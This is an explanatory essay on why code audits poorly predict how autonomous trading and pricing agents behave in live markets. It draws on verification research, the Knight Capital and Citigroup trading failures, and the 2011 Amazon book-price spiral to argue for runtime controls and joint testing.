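# Limits of code audits in predicting how autonomous agents behave in live markets

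## What a code audit checks and what a live market adds

A code audit is a structured review of a program's source code by people or software tools, usually before the program is used. The auditor compares the program with its specification, the written statement of what it should do, and reports where the two differ. Audits are useful to trading firms and exchanges because a small error in their software can quickly cost a lot of money.

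An autonomous agent is a program that chooses and carries out market actions without a person approving each one. Some agents follow a few fixed rules. Others rely on a neural network trained on past prices, or on a large language model that reads text and data and returns an action (a language-model agent). In *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl adopt an older definition, in which an agent senses its environment and acts on it "so as to effect what it senses in the future". Unlike a payroll program, which does not alter the hours it reads next month, a trading agent places orders that alter the prices it reads next, and other people's programs read those prices too. An auditor can therefore be right about every line of the code and still predict the agent's behavior badly.

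### What an audit can consist of

Cen and Alur (2024) define AI auditing as the systematic evaluation of a system, its development and its behaviour against criteria fixed in advance, and they count ongoing monitoring as one form of it. A code audit is narrower. It examines the program's text, and sometimes its configuration, through reading, static analysis and formal verification.

Reading the code is the oldest audit method. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017), a law-review article on how to hold automated decisions to account, acknowledges that a reader can learn what data a program takes in, what kind of output it can produce, and where it branches ("if the price is below this, do that"). Branches expose special cases that tests may never have triggered. But readers miss things. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming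 error that passed an open-source review and remained for two years in code anyone could read.

Static analysis uses a tool to examine code without running it. Such tools cover far more code than a person can, but conventional ones find only errors that match patterns their designers described. Kroll and colleagues note that the best commercial tools for finding Heartbleed's class of error missed it because its structure differed slightly from the patterns they looked for. Language models have since made the search less rigid. *FM-Agent* (2026) describes a system that generates specifications for the parts of a program and then reasons about what must be true before and after each piece of code runs. It found 522 bugs across four systems, three of which their developers had already tested well. In one compiler it found 339 bugs, while a comparison run that only asked a language model whether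 the code met its specification found 57.

Formal verification produces a computer-checked proof that a program meets its specification on every input that the proof covers, including inputs nobody thought to try. The facts to prove, called invariants, must stay true whatever data the program receives. Model checking, a related technique, searches the states that a model of the program can reach for one that breaks an invariant. It is useful for finding errors that occur only when events happen in a rare order, which a human reader will seldom spot. *Specula* (2026), which automates model checking for software that runs many processes at once, reports 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. Developers have so far confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs reported to them.

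A proof can be useful even when it reveals no new errors. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports no new memory-safety holes in the core library of the Rust programming language. But for each function it covered, the work guaranteed that whole classes of error cannot occur, which testing can never do.

But the guarantee is only as good as the specification, which people write by hand. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) found real errors in the specifications of Amazon library code that had already passed verification. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) traced the compiler's known problems to its specification and its trusted, unverified components, and none to the verified parts. Writing a specification also seems to be a good audit in itself. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) reports that engineers who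 had tested their system extensively were surprised at how many bugs they first noticed while drafting the specification and aligning it with the code.

Inspecting configuration means examining the machine as well as the program's text, to see which version of the program is installed, which versions of outside software it uses, and which settings are switched on. Kroll and colleagues point out that the same line of code can do radically different things depending on the version of a single outside component. They cite the crash of an Airbus A400M military transport, which Airbus attributed to a software configuration error. An inspection establishes only that the machine held this code with these settings on the day of the inspection.

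### One small order book

An exchange keeps an order book for each share or commodity, which lists the standing offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks) at each price. A new sell order trades with the highest bid first and, among bids at the same price, with the earliest. If that bid is smaller than the order, the bid disappears from the book and the rest of the order trades with the next bid. This continues until the order is complete or no remaining bid meets its price.

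Suppose the second column below shows the bids for a share. Agent A must sell 800 shares at whatever price it can get. Agent B, which belongs to another firm, has one rule: if the best bid falls below $9.95, sell 400 shares.

| Bid price | Shares wanted at the start | Left after agent A sells 800 | Left after agent B sells 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| $9.98 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| $9.95 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
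| $9.90 | 400 | 200 | 0 |
| $9.80 | 500 | 500 | 300 |

Agent A receives $7,961, or about $9.95 a share, instead of the $8,000 it would have received at the original best bid. Its order has lowered the best bid to $9.90, and this change in price caused by the order's own size is called its price impact. Every other program that reads the market now reads $9.90, which meets agent B's condition. B's order takes the last 200 shares at $9.90 and another 200 at $9.80. The price has fallen 2 per cent without any news about the company, and a third program with a threshold of $9.85 would sell next.

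This is a feedback loop, in which an agent's actions change the data that it or others act on next. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech by a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, describes the whole market as a loop in which data goes in, prices come out, and the changed state of the world supplies the next data. The 2 per cent fall is also a small case of emergent behaviour, since no line in either program calls for it. The outcome depended on who else was in the market. Buyers might have returned at $9.90, or the remaining bidders might have cancelled and let the price drop further.

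The same example shows formal verification at its best. Garg and Sarswat (2022), in *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges*, reduced the matching of orders to three properties. After each instruction, no remaining bid can trade with any remaining ask. A better-placed order trades in full before a worse-placed one trades at all. The system never loses, invents or alters orders. They proved by computer that any two programs with all three properties will produce the same matches from the same instructions. They then wrote a program that provably has these properties and compared its output with records derived from a real exchange. The two agreed for one stock, with about 16,000 instructions, but the checker found a mismatch for another, with about 15,000, which they traced to a cancellation logged before the order it cancelled. Garg and Sarswat (2024), in *Efficient and Verified Continuous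 Double Auctions*, also verified a faster version that handles ten million orders in under two minutes, so a regulator could check a busy day's trading in full.

These three properties are about as much as one could ask an audit to prove, but the fall from $10.00 to $9.80 satisfies all of them at every step. The proof takes the list of instructions as given, and the problem was which instructions arrived.

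### Five things that determine what an agent does

An agent's conduct depends on more than its code. It helps to separate five things and ask which of them an ordinary audit reaches.

| What determines conduct | Example | Does an ordinary audit cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Agent B's rule to sell when the bid is too low | Yes |
| Learned parameters | Numbers set by training on past prices | Seldom; the code shows the method of learning |
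| Stored state and configuration | Shares already held, the $9.95 threshold, component versions | In part, if the auditor inspects the live machine |
| Inputs | Current bids, news, messages | As types of possible input, without their actual sequence |
| Responses of others | Agent B's reaction to agent A's sale | No |

When an agent's parameters are learned, its source code does not contain its decision rule. Kroll and colleagues write that source code exposes "the machine learning method used and not the data-driven decision rule". An auditor can open the parameter file, but for GPT-3, an early large language model, that file held 175 billion numbers. Researchers showed in 2014 that a change to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify it with great confidence. Hall asks whether a tiny price movement might likewise flip a trading network from "buy"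 to "strong sell". Such a flip would not require an error in the code.

A code audit can cover many possible inputs with few tests. If static analysis shows that a program treats every price below $9.95 alike, a single test at $9.90 covers all of them, and Kroll and colleagues recommend combining static analysis with testing in this way. An audit still cannot predict the order in which real inputs will come, partly because the agent helps to produce them. Lybäck and Boman, two early designers of trading agents, observed in *Agent Trade Servers in Financial Exchange Systems* that a trader who chooses badly can learn little from it for a similar situation, "since there is no identifiable next time".

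Wing's *Trustworthy AI* describes verification as proving that a system M has a property P in an environment E. For a self-driving car, Wing's example, E includes traffic, roads and pedestrians. For a trading agent, E includes the other agents, whose owners keep them secret and change them often, and some of which exist to detect and exploit M's behaviour. To prove something about profits or price stability, an auditor has to specify E, and there seems to be no honest way to do that in full for a live market.

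An audit predicts the market's reaction to an agent poorly, but it predicts the agent's own limits well, because some properties concern only what the agent itself sends out and so hold in any environment. For example, if a proof shows that agent A can never have more than 500 shares on offer at once, that limit holds whatever its rivals do and whatever the price. Kroll and colleagues emphasise this kind of guarantee. They are sceptical about reviewing a finished program, since no method can settle every such question for every program, and they argue that designers should build systems from the start so that the important invariants are provable. They also note that someone who knows a program's internals knows better what to monitor once it runs.

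### Three kinds of failure

When a trading program does harm, "the software failed" can mean quite different things, and the difference decides whether an audit could have helped.

The simplest case is a defect in the code. Garg and Sarswat cite the exchange NYSE Arca, which failed to execute certain trades as its own rules required. The US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised the New York Stock Exchange for the failure. Some defects are subtler. Imandra, a company that sells verification software, analysed the rules that UBS said in 2015 it used to rank orders in its dark pool, a private trading venue that does not display its orders. Imandra found that the ranking was not transitive. Order X could rank ahead of Y, and Y ahead of Z, without X ranking ahead of Z, so a program would have no consistent way to sort the queue. Imandra had a product to promote, but the finding is a matter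 of logic. An audit should catch defects like these, and the remedy for missing them is a better audit.

However, Imandra worked from a public filing, not the running program. An audit can fail because the system reviewed differs from the one in use. The firm may run a different version from the one the auditor read, or the right version with the wrong settings. Kroll and colleagues stress that publishing source code does not show that the published code made a given decision. Logs do not fully prove this either, because they are ordinary files that someone can rewrite. Reading the code more carefully cannot reveal the difference, so someone has to check the machines running it.

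Code that works as specified can also cause harm. Agents A and B both did what their owners asked. Hall similarly distinguishes between a neural network that does not do what it was asked and one that follows a request that turns out to have been a mistake.

Adding "do not disrupt the market" to agent B's specification would turn its sale, and this last category generally, into a defect, but nobody could check that clause by examining agent B alone. Whether agent B disrupts the market also depends on agent A, the third program and how many bidders stay. The three properties of order matching, by contrast, mention only the instructions received and the trades produced. Examining each agent separately does not help much, since two programs that are each harmless alone may be harmful together.

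### Tests and controls outside the audit

Firms and exchanges therefore surround an audit with other devices, some of which the law requires.

Two of them, backtests and market simulations, come before launch. A backtest tries a strategy on past data. Backtests are cheap and nearly universal, but the recorded market does not respond to the strategy's trades. When agent A sells its 800 shares in a backtest, the next bid is the one recorded that day, and agent B does not react. A market simulation is an artificial market in which several programs trade and prices respond to their orders. It can reproduce the fall to $9.80 if its designers included something like agent B. Hall wants firms to test trading networks in such multi-agent environments and to keep testing after launch, because a network that keeps learning may change.

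The remaining devices act on live trading. A pre-trade check is an automatic test that can reject an order before it reaches the market. A cap of 500 shares per order would have blocked agent A's sale, but not the same sale split into two orders of 400. A surveillance alert flags orders that match a suspicious or dangerous pattern after they have been sent, so it prevents nothing unless a person or another program acts on it in time. A kill switch stops an agent from trading and can cancel its open orders, but it cannot reverse completed trades. Hall argues that trading networks need both internal stop limits and human oversight with a kill switch because nobody can fully remove the networks' unpredictability. A trading halt is a pause imposed by an exchange, or by a rule outside the agent, after a sharp price move. A halt triggered by a 1 per cent fall would have come after agent A's order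 and before agent B's.

These controls are also programs, so an auditor can examine them. A cap on order size is much easier to verify than the agent it limits, because it takes only a few lines of code, has an unambiguous specification and doesn't require predicting what other traders will do.

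## Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

Code review is most useful when a program contains a plain defect and its owner can read every line. Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, was running such a program on 1 August 2012. In 45 minutes it built up positions that cost the firm more than $460 million. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London typed a number into the wrong box, and software that mostly worked as designed sold $1.4 billion of European shares.

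### A retired function on the eighth server

The main public source on Knight's loss is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which investigated it. Its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) was part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The program at fault was SMARS, an order router. It received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's trading system and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled each parent. SMARS contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left in place. While Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded and stopped the function when the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. The move disabled the counter, so Power Peg would send child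 orders indefinitely if activated.

Nothing did for seven years. Then Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August 2012. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" would send an order to the new program on a server with the new code, but would still activate Power Peg on a server without it.

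SMARS ran on eight servers. Knight installed the new code on a few at a time from 27 July, and a technician missed one. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

From about 8:01 on the morning of the failure, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of Knight staff, each naming SMARS and giving the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

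When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were full, but it could not send that information to SMARS. Staff looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, and orders arriving at those servers then activated Power Peg too.

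By the end, 212 customer orders had turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of 74 others, so it owed shares it would have to buy back. It also paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) announced as its first enforcement action under the US market access rule.

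### Which check would have caught which mistake

Four kinds of check could have broken this chain, but at different links.

| Link in the chain | Reading the new code | Reading all the code | Checking the deployed servers | Live position limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power Peg left in the router after 2003 | Only by comparing it with the old version | Yes | Yes, if the check covered unused functions | No |
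| Counter moved in 2005 without a retest | No | Probably, though a test would have been surer | No | No |
| Flag reused in 2012 | Perhaps, if the reviewer knew its history | Yes | No | No |
| New code missing from the eighth server | No | No | Yes | No, but it would have cut the loss |
| 97 emails left unread | No | No | The emails pointed towards this check | No |
| New code removed from seven working servers | No | Perhaps, by showing what the flag would then do | Yes, if staff had compared the servers first | Trading would already have stopped |

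A reviewer who read only the new code would probably have approved it, and the seven working servers suggest that this would have been correct. Formal verification would have done no better. A sensible invariant for an order router is that it never trades more shares than the customer ordered. The new code should have satisfied this invariant and Power Peg should have violated it, but a proof about the new code would not have applied to a server where nobody had installed it.

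Reading all the code looks more promising, because a careful reader could have found an unused function, a flag that could still activate it and a counter in the wrong place. The best time to do this was 2005, when, according to the SEC, a written requirement to retest Power Peg could have revealed the fault. By July 2012, even a reader who had found all three might reasonably have concluded that the coming release would solve the problem, since Knight intended it to delete Power Peg.

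The easiest safeguard would have been to compare the files on the eight servers and notice that one was different, which required no understanding of the code. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of this kind could have averted the event. Knight's case is the standard example of the gap between a reviewed system and a deployed one because the gap was so small, with the right program on seven of the eight servers.

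A live position limit would have stopped most of the damage, though it would not have found any of these mistakes. Knight's unwanted trades accumulated in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Over the 45 minutes, the firm's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so enforcing the limit would have halted the router almost immediately. A limit that low might have interrupted ordinary business, since the account also held positions from other sources. But at the same average pace, a $200 million limit would have taken effect in less than a minute and a half.

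Knight relied instead on people watching a monitoring screen. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened. The screen did not display the limits, so viewers had to know them already, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The firm knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they breached limits on profit and loss.

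The SEC also says Knight lacked a simpler control, a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. This check would have enforced the router's invariant at runtime on all eight servers, regardless of which version of the code each one had.

### Fifty-eight million in the wrong box

A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, and a trader on Citigroup's London desk set out to sell $58 million of European shares as a routine hedge against part of the position. The order-entry system, PTE, had one box for the value of a basket of shares and another for the quantity, in units of the index. According to the *Final Notice* (2024), a penalty decision by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the quantity box. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

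PTE had a field that should have exposed the mistake by showing the basket's value, calculated as the number of units times the index price. That morning the price feed was unavailable, and the program substituted a price of -1. The field therefore showed -58,000,000, which looked right to a trader who expected to sell $58 million worth. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader checked only this one.

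A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the "soft" warnings, and chose to override them. A last confirmation box showed the value of the remaining basket as roughly $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The orders passed to Citigroup's automatic trading system, CitiSmart, and to an algorithm that divides a large order into pieces according to how heavily each share usually trades at that time of day. The algorithm started selling at 08:56, and the FCA found that it performed as the firm expected. At 09:07 the trader looked at a separate risk display, expecting the desk to be long by about $1.1 billion, and saw that it was short by $800 million and that the short position was growing quickly. The trader cancelled the basket at 09:10 after several attempts.

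| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked in the order-entry system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by CitiSmart during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before then | Parts of 283 orders | $1.4 billion |

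Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of large British banks and investment firms, fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, fined the group's German company €12.975 million (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The exchanges in Stockholm and Helsinki imposed smaller fines. *European regulators launch pre-trade algorithmic trading supervisory action* (Bray, 2024) reported a wider official response to the crash.

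### Why a warning is weaker than a block

PTE had two kinds of pre-trade check. A hard block cancelled an order, and the trader could not override it. A soft block produced a warning that the trader could dismiss. Both depend on a threshold, and their code may be almost identical, but only the hard block works regardless of what the trader believes. A warning leaves the final decision to the person who has just made the mistake and who usually still believes that the order is correct. The Citigroup trader had checked the value and seen the expected number.

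People also take warnings less seriously when they see too many. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk dismissed a PTE pop-up that contained a genuine and relevant warning about price limits. The trader explained that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data. That mistake cost little. In May 2022 the one warning about the total size of the basket was at the bottom of the 711, and it gave no total, only a message that the figure could not be found because market data was missing. The basket check and the value field both depended on market data that PTE did not have that morning.

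Citigroup's existing blocks worked, but their thresholds limited how much they stopped. PTE blocked any single stock order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. This removed more than half of the basket by value but let through 291 orders that were each acceptable on their own. London had no block on the basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, with a threshold of $4 billion in 2022, and the FCA concluded that the same block in London would have prevented the incident entirely. Citigroup added it eleven days after the incident. It also cut the threshold for a single stock order from $2 billion to $250 million.

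Another CitiSmart control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised that percentage from 5 to 15, and nobody reviewed it again until after the crash. At 15 per cent, the control suspended eight orders. The FCA found that at 5 per cent it would have suspended more and Citigroup would have sold less.

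A block limits the size of a mistaken order but doesn't detect mistakes below that limit. A trader who meant to sell $58 million and entered $580 million would have been well within New York's $4 billion limit. A tighter limit would catch more errors but would also reject more genuine orders, and a rejection can itself cause losses. In May 2018, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to transfer a client's position. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff saw the rejected purchase first, split it and sent an order for 2 million shares to the closing auction. They did not notice the rejected sale until the auction was over. Without the offsetting sale, the purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

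Citigroup's surveillance alerts did not stop the selling. CitiSmart raised 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds. The team that normally monitored them was on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass them on. That desk was busy calling colleagues and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team's system filtered out all but eight of the suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

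Nasdaq, which runs the Nordic exchanges, had trouble reaching anyone at Citigroup. Its staff tried the person Citigroup had registered as head of trading, but that person no longer held the job, according to Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*.

### Were these just ordinary errors?

A defender of audits could object that better review would have found every fault in these cases. Knight left a broken function in its router and forgot to update one server. Citigroup had a badly designed screen and no limit on the size of a basket. On this view, the cases seem to show that the two firms audited poorly, and they are weak evidence about the limits of auditing.

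A code audit could have helped Citigroup as well as Knight. A reviewer of PTE's code should have objected that the program replaced a missing price with -1 and displayed the result as a value, and that its size check produced no size when data was missing. These are ordinary programming faults, and someone could have fixed each in an afternoon.

Both firms had carried out reviews. Knight assessed its risk controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rules. According to the SEC, the assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, a method that cannot reveal a missing control. Later reviews did not cover what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or whether unused code on the servers needed a control.

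Citigroup's reviewers did better than Knight's, but their work did not prevent the 2022 error. In August 2020 Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders were overriding soft blocks in PTE appropriately, and warned that erroneous orders could get through and disrupt the market. The Prudential Regulation Authority acknowledges that the bank fixed a significant majority of the problems its auditors and compliance staff raised in those years. But in May 2022 a trader could still dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click.

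An accurate review can also become outdated quickly. In November 2020 Citigroup's auditors judged that its automatic pre-trade checks for electronic trading were well designed and working. Two months later technicians switched off a check in the firm's order router because another system already performed it. A software bug caused this to disable the router's checks on duplicate orders, volume and price as well. No one noticed for four months, since a disabled check raises no alerts. In May 2021 the router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second in a single share. The exchange spotted the problem, but the router had generated 1,066,493 orders by the time Citigroup's staff stopped it. An audit of the January change might have caught the bug, which did not exist at the time of the November review.

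Settings change even more often than code. In one Citigroup system that quoted prices to clients, traders changed the maximum order size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the firm's policy required. Thirty-one of those changes raised the maximum.

Citigroup also tested its systems one at a time. It had never tested how an order passed through all of them after a trader overrode a warning, as one did in May 2022. The Prudential Regulation Authority thought such a test could have exposed the gaps. The test would not have required knowledge of other market participants, because all the systems belonged to Citigroup.

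So the objection holds if "better review" includes checking what is installed, testing the systems together, repeating the work after every change and acting on the findings. That is much more than a code audit, and it still relies on someone thinking of the right error in advance. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote live prices. It fixed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised the firm for responding so narrowly, because the next erroneous orders came from a different program for a different reason. Similarly, Nasdaq Helsinki's disciplinary committee thought that an error like Citigroup's could easily happen again, and that it was therefore reasonable to expect controls that would stop it.

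### How much did other traders add?

Each firm's own orders followed from its code and inputs rather than emerging from interactions with other traders. Knight's Power Peg code would send orders indefinitely once its counter was disabled, and Citigroup's algorithm sold what the trader had entered. A check on its own orders could have stopped either firm, however the rest of the market behaved.

The movement in prices is harder to attribute. The SEC found that Knight's trades made up more than 20 per cent of the volume in 75 stocks and contributed to price moves of more than 5 per cent. In 37 of these stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. One would expect such moves from the price impact of Knight's trades alone. Other programs may have reacted, but the SEC's findings can be explained without them.

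Citigroup's case leaves more room for them. Share indices fell by about 6.5 per cent in Denmark, 7 per cent in Finland and 8 per cent in Sweden, while Fortune (2022) put the falls in France and the Netherlands at around 3 per cent. Bloomberg's *Citi's Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* reported that the selloff briefly erased €300 billion of market value. It quoted John Plassard of the bank Mirabaud, who blamed "all the algorithms and stops that were triggered" more than the original mistake. (A stop is a standing instruction to sell if the price falls to a given level, much like agent B's rule in the order-book example.)

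Plassard may well be right, but this was an outsider's opinion on a confusing day. Fortune also relayed a Reuters report that attributed the crash to a miscalculated index. Nasdaq later found that Citigroup was the largest seller and had triggered the fall. The two British regulators wrote only that the sales coincided with the fall.

By Nasdaq's account, prices in the Nordic markets returned to roughly their earlier levels after about seven minutes, yet Citigroup's order remained active for almost fourteen. Prices therefore seem to have recovered while Citigroup was still selling, which would be odd if its sales alone had set them. However, CitiSmart was suspending orders throughout, so the selling in those markets may have slowed early. With British markets closed for a holiday, there may also have been few buyers in the first minutes. The regulators' notices detail Citigroup's orders,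 but choosing between these explanations would also require records of everyone else's orders.

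## Two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon in 2011

Working out how other traders' programs affected the Citigroup crash would require the records of a whole market. In a smaller case, an outsider used the prices on a web page to work out how two booksellers' programs were pricing an out-of-print biology book. Neither program seems to have had a defect.

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes how a researcher in his Berkeley laboratory looked for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones. A seller called profnath offered one of the new copies for $1,730,045.91. A seller called bordeebook offered the other for $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

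Eisen kept reloading the page and found a daily pattern. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The first two prices already had this ratio. On 18 April the price peaked at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping.

Both rules make commercial sense. Eisen presumed that profnath had a copy and wanted it to be just the cheapest, like a shop that charges $9.98 because its neighbour charges $10. The reason bordeebook would always charge more than its only visible rival for a new copy is less obvious, but Eisen's preferred explanation was that it did not have the book. Some customers might pay extra to buy from bordeebook because it had a great many good ratings. It would then have to buy a copy elsewhere, probably from profnath, and its 27 per cent markup would leave a profit after it paid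 for the copy.

These are guesses based on the prices, but if they are right, an auditor who compared either program with its owner's specification would have approved it.

### The product of the two multipliers

In each round, profnath sets its price at *a* = 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and bordeebook then sets its price at *b* = 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each round therefore multiplies bordeebook's price by *ab*, or about 1.2684, an increase of almost 27 per cent. After *n* rounds, a starting price of *P* becomes *P* × (*ab*)ⁿ. At one round a day, a $100 book passes $1,000 on the tenth day, $1 million on the 39th and $23 million on the 52nd.

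The $100 starting price is only an illustration, but the recorded prices fit the formula closely. Applying the formula for ten rounds to bordeebook's first recorded price gives a result within $50 of the peak, which suggests that Eisen's laboratory found the listing about ten days before the peak.

Prices grow without limit if the product *ab* is above 1, shrink towards zero if it is below 1, and stay level if it is exactly 1.

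| One seller's multiplier | The other's multiplier | Change per round | A $100 price after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9983 | 1.270589 | +26.8% | $1,078 |
| 0.9983 | 0.9983 | −0.3% | $96.65 |
| 0.75 | 1.270589 | −4.7% | $61.75 |
| 1.270589 | 1.270589 | +61.4% | $12,025 |

Each real multiplier appears in one row where prices rise and another where they fall. Bordeebook's rule always adds 27 per cent to the rival's price, but prices still fall if the rival undercuts it by more than about 21 per cent. Profnath's rule always undercuts, yet prices rise if the rival adds more than about 0.17 per cent. An auditor who knows only one multiplier therefore can't predict which way prices will go.

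Backtesting each program against recorded prices would not have revealed the problem. If the rival's recorded price were $100 every day, profnath's program would charge $99.83 and bordeebook's would charge $127.06, and both prices would look sensible.

Eisen doubted that his laboratory had found the only upward price spiral of this kind. Falling prices may attract less attention, but they seem to be common. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that online sellers cut their prices by 16.93 per cent when they started using repricing tools, and that prices in their markets fell by 9.67 per cent.

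### Why separate checks do not add up

An auditor might try to verify each bookseller's program separately and combine the results, using an engineering method called assume-guarantee reasoning. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) explains that each component comes with an assumption about its environment and a guarantee about its own behaviour if that assumption holds. If every component's guarantee satisfies the others' assumptions, the auditor can combine the proofs.

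Under a true contract for bordeebook, if profnath charges at most $200, bordeebook will charge at most $254.12. But for profnath to stay within $200, bordeebook must charge no more than $200.34, and bordeebook's guarantee is too weak to satisfy that assumption. Choosing a higher limit does not help, because both figures rise in proportion. The two contracts are compatible only if the product of the multipliers is at most 1, so the method works here, but the auditor needs both multipliers to use it.

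Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a similar result about what AI agents can do when they combine their abilities. Suppose one agent can read customers' private files but cannot send messages outside the company, and another can send messages but cannot read the files. Neither can leak a file alone, but together they can. In Spera's smallest counterexample, two harmless capabilities likewise combine to produce a forbidden one. In a sample of 900 recorded tasks that used several software tools, 42.6 per cent included a step that needed more than one capability at once. The condition for this kind of failure is therefore common, though that figure doesn't measure how often harm follows.

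Spera works for a company with a provisional patent on the paper's methods, and acknowledges that logicians and security researchers already knew of similar failures. The theorem does not affect limits on a program's own output, such as agent A's cap of 500 shares on offer, but problems arise with properties that depend on what the other program does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends testing for behaviour that emerges when agents interact, even if evaluators have judged each agent safe.

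### Unknown rivals

Neither seller could have run this test properly in April 2011, because each would have needed the other's program. Eisen recovered both rules from public prices, but only because each rule simply multiplied the other seller's price by a constant, which he could find by dividing one price by the other. It would have been much harder to infer a rule that also depended on stock levels or recent sales, or one that a program had learned from experience.

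Even a correct inference about a pricing rule may stop holding. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, still 1.270589 times profnath's. So bordeebook's rule seems to have still been in use, while something had overridden or changed profnath's. Eisen told UPI (2011) that an Amazon employee had probably seen the prices and corrected them by hand.

Companies that sell pricing software also change their pricing rules deliberately. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* describes "resetting" strategies, in which a seller regularly raises its price, hoping competitors will follow. An audit of how a program behaves among rivals that only undercut prices would be out of date once one of them adopted such a strategy.

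*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls the general problem a "joint evaluation gap", which arises when several organisations' agents interact and no single organisation can inspect the whole system. It advises organisations to assume that any counterparty may be hostile where agents meet without shared rules. That advice seems reasonable here too, because once Eisen and the people he talked to could predict the sellers' prices to five significant digits, they started thinking about how to exploit that.

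New sellers can also list a copy at any time. Suppose that a third seller offers a new copy at a fixed $150, and that profnath's program undercuts the cheapest new copy. Profnath's price can never exceed $149.75, and bordeebook's stays below about $190.50. The spiral stops even though neither original program has changed, and it starts again if the third seller's copy sells.

Testing every possible number of participants one at a time would never end. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) prove that, for certain classes of system, checking a particular number of agents, called the cutoff, is enough to establish the result for any number. No such method can work for all systems, and the classes must be defined in advance. The cutoff therefore covers additional agents of a known kind, but a seller with a new kind of rule would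 require a new proof.

### Rice's theorem and what it leaves possible

Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation from the early 1950s, provides another argument against relying on audits. Under the theorem, no procedure can correctly determine in finite time, for every program, whether the program has a given property. This applies when the property concerns what a program does rather than how its text is written, and when some programs have the property and others don't. The programs must also come from a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on time or memory.

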